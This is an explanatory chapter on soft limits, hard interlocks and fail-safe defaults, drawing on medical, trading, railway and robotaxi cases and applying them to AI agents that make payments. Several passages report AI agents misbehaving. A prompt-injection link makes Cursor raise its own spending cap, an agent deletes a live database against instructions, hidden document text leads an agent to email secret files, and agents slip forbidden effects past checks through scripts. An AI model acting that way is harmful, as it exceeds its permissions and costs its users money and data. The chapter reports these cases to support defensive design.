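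Doctors and nurses often raise a dose deliberately, and the records do not identify which overrides were mistakes, so these figures do not show that staff ignored thousands of dangerous errors. The large share for hard limits is also partly due to the design, because nobody can continue past a hard limit with the same settings. Still, if staff override more than nine warnings in ten, a designer cannot assume that a warning will stop the next serious error.

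Soft limits can be useful even when people override most of them. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) covers about 370,000 infusion starts in one neonatal intensive care unit. Nurses overrode 79% of the alerts at the upper soft limit, but they cancelled or reprogrammed 2,093 infusions in response to the other alerts. The upper hard limits stopped only 160 attempts, some of them at many times the maximum dose. The researchers examined 20 of these attempts and found 15 real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have been raising the rate to fill the tubing quickly.

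The hard limit therefore caught a few extreme doses, while the soft limit prompted staff to reconsider many smaller excesses. Setting both makes sense if the soft limit does not interrupt staff too often. In one month, a single baby in the unit accounted for three quarters of alerts, with 827 for two drugs. A nurse who has to dismiss so many expected warnings may easily dismiss an important one.

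Strict limits can also drive people to avoid the system. In Melton and colleagues' unit, nurses ran 13% of infusions outside the drug library, where even the hard dose limits do not apply. They did so partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they used. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* reports that some hospital departments bypassed the library 34% of the time. Staff found some limits too restrictive, and the hospital revised the library to reduce alert fatigue and bypassing. When the workshop's owner calculates the cost of blocked orders, she should also consider whether staff will buy supplies through another account.

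### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value in dollars. This created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

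One field on the screen should have shown the correct value, but the system that supplied its price data was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued without checking other fields that showed the correct value.

The order system then opened a window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the second British regulator involved, counts 65 hard blocks among them in its *Final Notice* (2024), and the rest were soft. One of the soft warnings was for a $100 million limit on the value of the whole basket. Because of the missing price data, the warning for this limit showed only that the system could not find the value. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click, without having to scroll through them.

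A final window gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The table shows what happened to the basket, using the FCA's figures.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intended | – | $58 million |
| Entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Stopped on entry to the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
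| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | – | $1.4 billion |

The trading system was spreading the sales over the day, so only a small part of the basket reached the market in 14 minutes. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Monitoring staff received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 and cancelled the orders at 9:10. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

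Citigroup had no hard limit in London on the total value of a basket of orders. The order system blocked any single share order above $2 billion, but the average order in this basket was only about $1.3 billion. With 349 orders, that limit would in theory allow a basket of almost $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard limit on whole baskets in 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket.

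A hard limit of $4 billion would have been almost 70 times the intended trade, so it would hardly ever have interrupted ordinary work. It would still have blocked the mistaken basket, which was 111 times the limit. A very loose hard limit can therefore be worth having alongside a much tighter soft one, because it stops the largest errors even when the user clicks through every warning, though it doesn't stop small ones.

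### Human approval as a soft limit

The office manager's approval of held orders is a soft limit, so it protects the workshop only if she notices that something is wrong. Users of AI programming agents are in a similar position, since many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file.

The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. The gap suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command, though they may simply want a different plan.

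Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop examining requests after seeing many of them. But fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers also had little to lose, as they were not working on their own code. Anthropic published the results to support replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. An independent study of people working on their own projects would be stronger evidence.

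People also approve dangerous actions because the request does not show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not give them enough information. For example, an agent may ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products are a raw one-line command.

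*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside even a full description of it. An order for $240 of hinges may look sensible to the office manager unless she sees that the agent bought the same hinges from another vendor that morning. The gate should therefore show her the day's earlier orders and the reason for the purchase.

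### How often to ask

Asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests with one who receives hundreds. The first can read each request carefully, while the second is likely to approve a harmful action mixed in with routine ones. If the reviewer tires, safety is highest when the system sends only some actions for review.

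Suppose the workshop's agent places 20 harmful orders a year. If the gate sends the manager one large or unusual order a day, 12 of the harmful ones might reach her, and she reads carefully and stops ten. If the gate sends her all 40 orders each day, every harmful order reaches her, but she skims them and stops only four. These figures are invented, but they show why the number of orders sent for review is a poor measure of how many errors the review catches.

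The approval threshold affects the quality of the review as well as how much time it takes. At the $1,000 daily cap, the manager receives about 40 legitimate orders a year, or less than one a week. At a $200 cap, she would receive about eight a week, which she could probably still read. If an agent asks for approval several hundred times in one working session, its user can't realistically examine each request.

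*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to send people fewer requests. The gate first refuses anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. Designers sort the actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. The workshop might refuse all orders from unknown vendors, allow cheap orders that it can return, and send the manager any order for custom-cut timber, which vendors don't take back.

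Another method is to confine the agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated part of the computer, and let it act there without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that this reduced approval requests by 84%. Because the user then reviews fewer actions, safety depends more on the sandbox, and a mistake in its settings can expose files or accounts that the user thought were out of reach.

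By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Anthropic's command-line agent had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking for permission. Almost all of these users had rules broad enough to let the agent run practically any code. A user who wants to avoid one repeated question can therefore remove the limit for every later task.

Software that learns from past approvals could raise a limit without anyone deciding to. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. A program that treats those clicks as signs of trust would ask for approval less and less often, even if the user had clicked through only because they were tired.

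*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more of an agent's actions automatically but also interrupt it more often, so they have not necessarily stopped supervising it. This approach may suit work that users can watch and undo. It is less suitable for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts the agent.

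### Who can raise the limit

A spending cap offers little protection if the person or program it restricts can change it. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company's entire Cursor budget in one sitting* reports that in 2025 a developer at the security company OX Security used up the firm's monthly budget for Cursor, an AI programming tool, within hours. He then found that he could raise the company's limit to more than $1 million even though he was not an administrator, and the administrator received no notification.

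By default, ordinary team members could increase Cursor's spending limit. Its documentation stated that administrators could do so, which many customers would take to mean that nobody else could. Cursor offered spending controls, but customers had to switch them on. Charges could take hours or days to appear, and until then a company might not notice that somebody had removed its cap.

OX Security also demonstrated how an outsider could exploit the flaw. The attacker sends a team member a link that, when clicked, inserts instructions into Cursor's chat. Following them, Cursor opens the billing settings, raises the limit and saves the change. A second link starts an endless series of requests, which the company pays for up to the new limit. The tool could raise its own budget because it could act through the account of a user who had permission to do so. ITPro does not report that criminals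 had used the attack.

The workshop can prevent this by storing its caps in the payment program, under a login that only the owner has. Neither the agent nor the office manager can then change them, although the manager can still approve a single order. The program should message the owner about every change through a channel the agent does not control, so that she finds out if somebody has stolen her login. Staff can safely be allowed to lower a cap or stop the agent, because the worst result is a delayed purchase.

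Even an authorised change can leave a limit too loose. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets unusually volatile. According to the FCA, nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the mistaken basket of orders in May 2022. The old threshold would have suspended more of those orders. Citigroup restored it four days after the incident.

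An expiry date would have forced somebody to look at that threshold sooner. In the neonatal unit that Melton and colleagues studied, a team from several professions instead reviewed the pump libraries every month, and the unit updated them four or five times a year. Such reviews can tighten limits that have become too loose and relax those that staff keep overriding for good reasons.

*Change control* is a procedure for deciding, checking and recording changes to a limit. Whoever raises a limit should first ask which other safeguards relied on the old value. With MCAS, the assumption that pilots could recover depended on how far the system could move the stabiliser. For the workshop, a higher daily cap might exceed what the bank account can cover, or allow orders so large that the firm cannot return them in time. The owner should therefore recalculate the yearly cost and test the new cap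 with a few deliberately faulty orders before it takes effect.

Suppose the workshop wins a large contract and raises its daily cap from $1,000 to $5,000 for two weeks. If the payment program has two faults a year and spends the full cap each time, the increase adds an average of about $307 in losses over those two weeks. If the owner forgets to lower the cap, it adds $8,000 a year. The program should therefore require an end date for every increase and automatically restore the old cap on that date.

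## Hard interlocks

An interlock prevents an action until certain conditions are true, and nobody can approve an exception. With a soft limit, by contrast, the office manager can still approve an order that has been held. Some interlocks block the action physically, and others use the logic of a circuit or program.

Railways have used interlocks since the nineteenth century. Points are the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another. A train can derail if the points shift beneath it, and it can hit another train if the signal shows clear while the track ahead is occupied. Signalling engineers prevent this with a rule such as:

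clear signal = points set for the route AND points locked AND track ahead empty

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, and only one allows a clear signal. If any condition is false, the signal stays at danger, whether a signaller forgot to lock the points, a motor jammed or a computer sent the wrong command.

In an old signal box, metal bars between the levers stop the signaller from pulling the signal lever until the points lever is in the right position. Newer systems apply the same logic with relays or computers. They pass a weak current through the rails and detect a train when its wheels short-circuit the rails.

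A second rule restricts the points:

move points = signal at danger AND no train on the points

The conditions for clearing a signal have to stay true until the train has passed. Otherwise, a signaller could clear the signal and then move the points under the train. Many interlockings also keep the points locked for a while after a signal returns to danger, in case an approaching train cannot stop in time.

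### The turntable of the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients, relied mainly on software to enforce conditions like these. It gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records but could not get details of how the manufacturer developed its software.

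Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the machine to work in two modes. In electron mode, magnets spread a beam of electrons over shallow tissue. In X-ray mode, used for deeper tissue, the electron beam struck a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped flattener made the X-ray beam uniform. The flattener absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the beam current of electron mode.

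A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. It also had a third position with a mirror and a light, which staff used to line up the patient with the beam off. The beam was dangerous if it came on with the turntable in the wrong position or at the wrong strength for the mode. In simplified form, the machine needed this interlock:

beam on = (X-ray mode AND target and flattener in place) OR (electron mode AND low current AND magnets spreading the beam)

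AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and separate circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25. Three small switches reported the turntable's position to the computer, which both moved the turntable and checked its position. One programmer had written the software over several years, and some of it came from earlier Therac machines.

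### Six overdoses

A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it, but the patients in the table received their overdoses on smaller areas.

| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads | Effect on the patient | Fault |
|---|---:|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
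| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | Unknown |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Skin ulcer and dead tissue; survived after surgery | Unknown |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | Data entry |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Brain damage; died after three weeks | Data entry |
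| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications | Counter |

In Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and showed that it had delivered no dose. Pressing the P key to proceed was normal procedure, and the operator did so four times. At another clinic, a therapist reported about 40 minor dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Like the nurses who override most pump alerts, operators had learned that these stops rarely indicated a real problem.

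AECL blamed a faulty turntable switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. A consultant hired by the clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985. AECL had not installed one when the machine injured the last four patients.

### Two software faults

The data-entry fault caused both overdoses in Tyler. It depended on how quickly the operator corrected a mistake:

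1. She typed "x" for X-ray, and the software began setting up the machine, which took about eight seconds.
2. Before it had finished, she moved the cursor back, changed the "x" to "e" for electron and returned to the bottom of the screen.
3. One part of the software read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. Another part had already set the beam for X-rays and did not notice the change.
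5. The screen showed "beam ready", and she switched on the beam.

The beam was now at X-ray strength, and nothing was spreading it. It overwhelmed the radiation detectors, so they registered far too little. The display showed 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested, and she pressed P to continue. The first patient had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get up when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

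AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the fault and reportedly said that an overdose was impossible. The clinic resumed treatments, and four days later the second patient received a fatal dose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator and found that they could reproduce the fault only by editing the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would.

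The last overdose, in Yakima, came from a fault in the software interlock. While setting up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could hold only numbers up to 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, while the turntable was still in the mirror position, and the full beam came on. AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value.

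The causes of the first three overdoses remain uncertain. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton accident, because it resembled the last accident in Yakima.

### The Therac-20 had the same fault

After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger investigated a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago. Whenever a new class of students began using it, the machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that unusual ways of editing the treatment settings triggered the same data-entry fault that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance.

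This is close to a controlled comparison, since the two machines had the same fault but different protection against it. The Therac-20's designers did not need to know about this error to protect patients from it, though the comparison does not show that their hardware would have stopped every software error.

The interlocks also hid the fault. Because the Therac-20 had injured nobody, its users had little reason to look for a software error behind the blown fuses, and AECL reused some of the Therac-20's routines in the Therac-25. As Leveson and Turner point out, a routine that is safe in one machine may be dangerous in another. Before removing an interlock, an engineer should find out how often it has operated and why.

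### Why the FDA required hardware

After the Tyler accidents, AECL first sent clinics a letter asking them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter explained neither the defect nor the danger, and ordered AECL to produce a plan for correcting the machine. AECL was still working on the plan when a different fault caused the second Yakima patient's overdose.

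The FDA then recommended that clinics stop routine treatment with the Therac-25, and it required a hardware interlock on the turntable. In an internal memo, the director of the FDA's radiological products division wrote that the agency could not find "all potential failure modes and conditions of the software". He thought AECL's latest correction might work, but he saw no reason to believe it removed the last dangerous error. Ed Miller, another FDA official, later explained why more testing would not resolve this doubt. The known faults appeared only when an operator acted within a very short period, and the machines had run for thousands of hours without triggering them.

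AECL added a sensor that measured the turntable's position independently, and a circuit that blocked the beam if the position was wrong. Another new circuit shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, without going through the software. The old software had waited for three high readings in a row, which took about 0.3 seconds. An AECL manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima overdose if the company had installed them in time. If he was right, changes made because of one software fault would also have prevented an overdose caused by another fault that nobody had yet found.

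Hardware also needs checking. The FDA noticed that AECL's description of the turntable circuit had the high and low signals reversed. Still, a small circuit with one purpose is easier to review than a whole treatment program. Miller concluded that the FDA could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the added protection would prevent another catastrophe.

### Safety figures without evidence

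Before the accidents, AECL calculated a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. Its report did not justify either figure, and the analysis explicitly left out remaining programming errors.

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL claimed that its changes to the turntable switches had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, though it did not know what had caused the accident. The physicist at the hospital in Yakima, where the next accident happened, wrote that staff investigating it had not believed the first patient there received an overdose, partly because of this supposed improvement.

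Leveson and Turner warn that such calculations leave out whatever is hard to measure, even when it matters more than the rest. A later AECL analysis included software but assigned the same failure rate to every kind of software error. Leveson and Turner compare this to using one rate for every possible failure of a car.

*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) reports that designers still replace hardware protection with software, or let software control the hardware that remains. Leveson writes that in every software-related accident she has studied, a risk assessment had persuaded managers that the accident could not happen. These cases show that a low risk estimate is a poor reason to remove an interlock, though they cannot show how often such estimates are right, because her sample consists of accidents.

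### What makes an interlock hard

The Therac-25's software could refuse to turn on the beam, but it was not a *hard interlock*, which has three properties.

A hard interlock has its own sensor and its own means of stopping the action. If the treatment computer reads the turntable switches and also controls the beam, one software fault can defeat both the sensing and the stopping. AECL's later turntable sensor and circuit could detect a wrong position and keep the beam off without relying on the computer.

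A system cannot alter the hard interlock that limits it. The Therac-25's software included a routine that let operators change interlock limits. The later shutdown circuit had a fixed threshold, and only administrative staff could reset the circuit. A software interlock can also have this property if it runs under an account that the limited system cannot use.

Finally, a hard interlock works only if no other route leads to the effect it is meant to prevent. A lock on a railway's main points does not protect a train if another set of points can send a second train into its path. AI agents can have many such routes. *ActPlane* (2026) found that checks on an agent's individual tool calls often miss a forbidden effect when it happens inside a script that the call starts.

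### A gate for an AI agent

A gate can act as a hard interlock for an AI agent if the agent cannot carry out its actions directly. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, divide the process into three steps:

1. *Propose*: the model fills in a structured request, choosing from a fixed list of action types.
2. *Decide*: a conventional program, with no language model in it, checks the request against explicit rules.
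3. *Execute*: if the answer is yes, another trusted program carries out the action.

They write the decision as a function:

σ(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

For the workshop, the action might be "pay", with the vendor and amount as parameters and the agent's spending so far that day as context. Bhattarai and Vu prove that no sequence of outputs from the model can cause an action that is missing from the list or that σ denies. Their theorem assumes that σ is *deterministic* (the same input always gives the same answer), that it does not use a language model, and that every action passes through it. In computer security, the last condition is called *complete mediation*.

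The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so most of the work is building a system that satisfies them. It assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even if the agent misunderstands its task or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Bhattarai and Vu limit the guarantee to *authorisation*, meaning that the system takes no action that the rules forbid, though an allowed action can still do harm.

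*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) expresses a similar guarantee in terms of the system's successive states, s₀ to sₙ:

for every k from 0 to n, sₖ satisfies Φ

Here Φ is a set of safety conditions, such as "no more than $1,000 spent today". The system starts in a safe state, and the gate carries out an action only if the next state will also be safe. If it refuses, the state stays the same. No sequence of actions can then lead to an unsafe state, provided that every action goes through the gate, the model can neither read nor change the gate, and the gate correctly predicts what each action will do.

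Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, add that the gate must receive true information about what the agent is doing and what has happened before. This requirement corresponds to the separate sensor on the Therac-25's turntable. If an agent could report a $5,000 order as $50, the gate would apply its rule correctly to the wrong number. The paper's guarantee also covers only the rules somebody has written.

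### Rules in the prompt

The simplest way to restrict an agent is to put the rule in its prompt, the model's written instructions. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the model may not comply. She describes a programming agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Suitable access controls would have prevented the deletion.

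Rules in an agent's prompt reduce violations but do not eliminate them. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break a rule. It carried out a forbidden action in more than 98% of cases without the rules in its prompt and in 13 to 15% with them. With the rules, it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Because the test requests were designed to cause violations, these figures do not show how often an agent breaks rules in ordinary work.

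In every violation in that test, the agent used a permitted tool in a forbidden way. A $500 limit on transfers is one example of a rule that forbids some uses of a permitted tool. A gate can enforce this limit by comparing two numbers, whereas a model has to keep track of the rule, interpret it and apply it each time. Shang and colleagues did not test a complete set of coded checks, but they note that operators can use such checks directly where they exist.

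Models also differ in how well they follow the same instructions. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7% overall, but the rates for individual models ranged from 25% to 85%. Some of those rules depended on facts that the model could not see, so following instructions would not have been enough, and a gate would need access to those facts too. *SOCpilot* (2026), a test of models that propose responses to computer attacks, also found different violation rates under identical instructions. After a deterministic check, the rates fell close to zero for all the models.

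Palumbo and colleagues compared a prompt warning with a gate, using an agent that summarised documents and sent emails. One document contained hidden instructions to send secret files to an outsider. The agent sent the files in all five trials when it had only the warning, and in none when it had the gate. With the gate, it still completed the five harmless tasks. Five trials with a small model are weak evidence about how often such attacks succeed, but the gate blocked the email without relying on the model to detect the hidden instructions.

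A gate can also block useful work. On a larger set of tasks, Palumbo and colleagues added a gate to an agent whose prompt already repeated the user's request as a defence. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it wasn't under attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. But in a simulation of airline customer service, a gate raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, because many of the actions it blocked were mistakes. A gate's effect on useful work therefore depends on how closely its rules match what the agent needs to do.

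Instructions that are too vague to code belong in the prompt. For example, the workshop's owner can ask the agent to buy varnish of decent quality, but she cannot easily write a simple program to check this. The spending limits are worth repeating in the prompt too, because the agent will then propose fewer orders that the gate has to stop.

### The workshop's gate as a rule

The workshop's gate already checks the vendor and both spending limits. The owner can add conditions for the delivery address and repeated orders, and combine them all in one rule:

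```
pay =  vendor is on the approved list
       AND delivery address is the workshop
       AND order number is new
       AND ( ( cost is at most $200
               AND spent + reserved + cost is at most $1,000 )
             OR manager has approved this exact order )
```

"Cost" means the most that the firm could owe, as before. The manager's approval can replace the two spending conditions but none of the others:

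| Proposed order, with the first three conditions true unless stated | Spent and reserved today | Manager approved | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Hinges for $155 | $700 | No | Pay |
| Hinges for $240 | $300 | No | Hold for the manager |
| Hinges for $240 | $300 | Yes | Pay |
| Sandpaper for $90, unknown vendor | $0 | Yes | Refuse |

The gate should check each of these facts independently of the agent. It looks up the vendor's payment details in the owner's list, gets the price from the vendor and calculates the day's spending from its own ledger. The manager approves orders through her own login, because if the gate accepted the words "approved by manager" in a request from the agent, the agent could bypass both spending limits.

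The gate also has to pay for the same order it checked. Suppose the manager approves $240 of hinges, and the agent changes the quantity before the payment. Paying for the changed order would repeat the error at Tyler, where one part of the software used the old entry and another used the new one. To prevent this, the gate makes its own copy of the order, shows that copy to the manager and pays from it. Any change creates a new order that needs a new check.

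The rule has six yes-or-no conditions, which make 64 combinations, and only five of these lead to a payment. The owner can have a program test all 64, which nobody could do for everything a language model might write. These tests would not reveal a timing fault, so the gate must also finish checking and reserving money for one order before it starts on the next. The rule governs only payments that pass through the gate, so the bookkeeper still has to reject invoices without an order number, and the agent must have no access to the card details or the gate's settings.

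## Fail-safe states

If the workshop's payment program crashes, the agent cannot buy anything by card, because only that program holds the card details. This design is fail-safe because the crash itself stops the spending and leaves the system in a safe state, even if nobody notices. If the owner had instead given the agent the card and told it to check each order with the program, a crash might have removed the limits.

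### How a failure triggers the safe action

On early trains with air brakes, the driver sent compressed air down a pipe to press the brakes against the wheels, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. The automatic air brake, which George Westinghouse developed in the 1870s, uses the pressure in the pipe to keep the brakes off:

1. A compressor on the locomotive fills a pipe that runs the length of the train, and the pipe fills a reservoir on each carriage.
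2. While the pressure in the pipe stays high, a valve on each carriage keeps air out of the brake cylinder.
3. To brake, the driver lets air out of the pipe. If a hose bursts or the train breaks in two, the air escapes without him.
4. As the pressure falls, the valve on each carriage lets air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder.
5. The air presses the brakes against the wheels, and every carriage slows down.

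Each carriage stores its own air, so braking does not depend on the locomotive or the broken pipe. Drivers also use the same mechanism at every station, so a fault is unlikely to stay hidden for long.

Chemical plants often use springs for the same purpose. In the distillation column, compressed air could hold open the valve that supplies the heater. If the air supply fails, a spring closes the valve and the heating stops. A cooling-water valve usually needs a spring that opens it, because a loss of cooling could itself create a hazard. Designers must choose the safe position for each valve separately.

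A *dead man's switch* stops a machine when its operator lets go. A train driver holds down a pedal, and the brakes come on if he releases it. An unconscious driver may slump onto the pedal, so on many trains the driver must also press a button at intervals.

A *watchdog timer* does a similar job for software. It is a circuit that counts down from, say, two seconds, and the program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the resets stop and the circuit restarts the computer or shuts down the machine. Programmers can accidentally defeat the timer by letting a background routine send the resets, since that routine may keep running after the main program has frozen. The program should reset the timer only after all its essential tasks have reported progress.

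These devices respond when pressure, power or a regular signal disappears. They don't help if a controller keeps running but gives the wrong commands. The Therac-25's computer was still running when the machine delivered the overdoses in Tyler, so a watchdog timer would probably not have prevented them.

### Refusal as the default

In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed eight design principles for computer security, including "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses every action that no rule explicitly permits. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* reviews the list.

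Saltzer and Schroeder argue that an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so the people affected soon complain, whereas an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the workshop's owner misspells a timber merchant on her list of approved vendors, the gate refuses the next order and she corrects the entry. If she kept a list of banned vendors instead and misspelled a fraudulent one, the gate would allow payments to it. The list would also omit every fraudster she had not yet heard of.

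A gate is *fail-closed* if it blocks the action whenever it cannot complete its check, for instance because a price is missing or the ledger does not respond. Citigroup's software did the opposite when it used −1 for a missing price and let the trader click through the warnings.

Refusal can also be dangerous. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that denying access may not be an adequate default for computers that control cars and aircraft. If a car's computer cannot verify that a braking command is genuine, ignoring it may cause a crash. *A Contemporary Look* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which needs a different default on each side of the door so that outsiders cannot come in but people inside can leave in an emergency.

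### What a fail-safe design requires

A fail-safe design has to meet three conditions:

- **A safe state exists.** The system can do no serious harm in it.
- **The system can reach that state from every operating state,** even after the failure that makes it necessary.
- **The state stays safe** until somebody can deal with the problem.

A train usually meets these conditions by stopping. If a carriage catches fire in a tunnel, however, it may be safer to drive out before stopping, so some railways let the driver override a passenger's emergency brake. Air slowly leaks from the brakes of a parked train, so the crew also has to apply mechanical ones.

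An aircraft in flight is safe only after landing, and it may have to fly for hours to reach a runway. Its essential controls therefore have to be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a part fails. Designers achieve this by installing several computers, power supplies and hydraulic systems. If there are only two computers, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, but with three the system can follow the two that agree. Some designs switch to a simpler controller instead. Extra computers don't help if they all have the same software fault.

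A single function on an aircraft can still be fail-safe if the aircraft can fly without it. Boeing's redesigned MCAS, for example, switches off when its two sensors disagree.

A car can usually stop within seconds, but its safety then depends on where it stops and what is around it. Engineers of driverless cars call the intended fallback a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, even if another available state would carry less risk.

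### The Cruise robotaxi that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but ran over her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her trapped underneath.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its cars could respond to a collision by staying where they were or by pulling over out of traffic. The software chose between these according to the location of the impact, its apparent severity and the other road users involved. Koopman's timeline shows how quickly it made the wrong choice:

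| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---:|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see it already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software slow the taxi down |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

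It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Without the wheel slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Koopman worked from partly redacted reports that Cruise had commissioned.

The taxi was already in a safer state than the one it tried to reach by pulling over. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. The software made the taxi pull over, as its designers intended after a side impact, but it had misclassified the collision and did not detect the person under the car.

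Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced this design, though he has no direct evidence of Cruise's reasons. He recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone under the car. Since Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, even a short wait might have given them time to intervene.

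Cruise recalled 950 units of the software and changed it so that a car would stay put in this situation. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, there would be one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

### The Waymo robotaxis that waited for help

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars still sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up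 and some cars waited in traffic.

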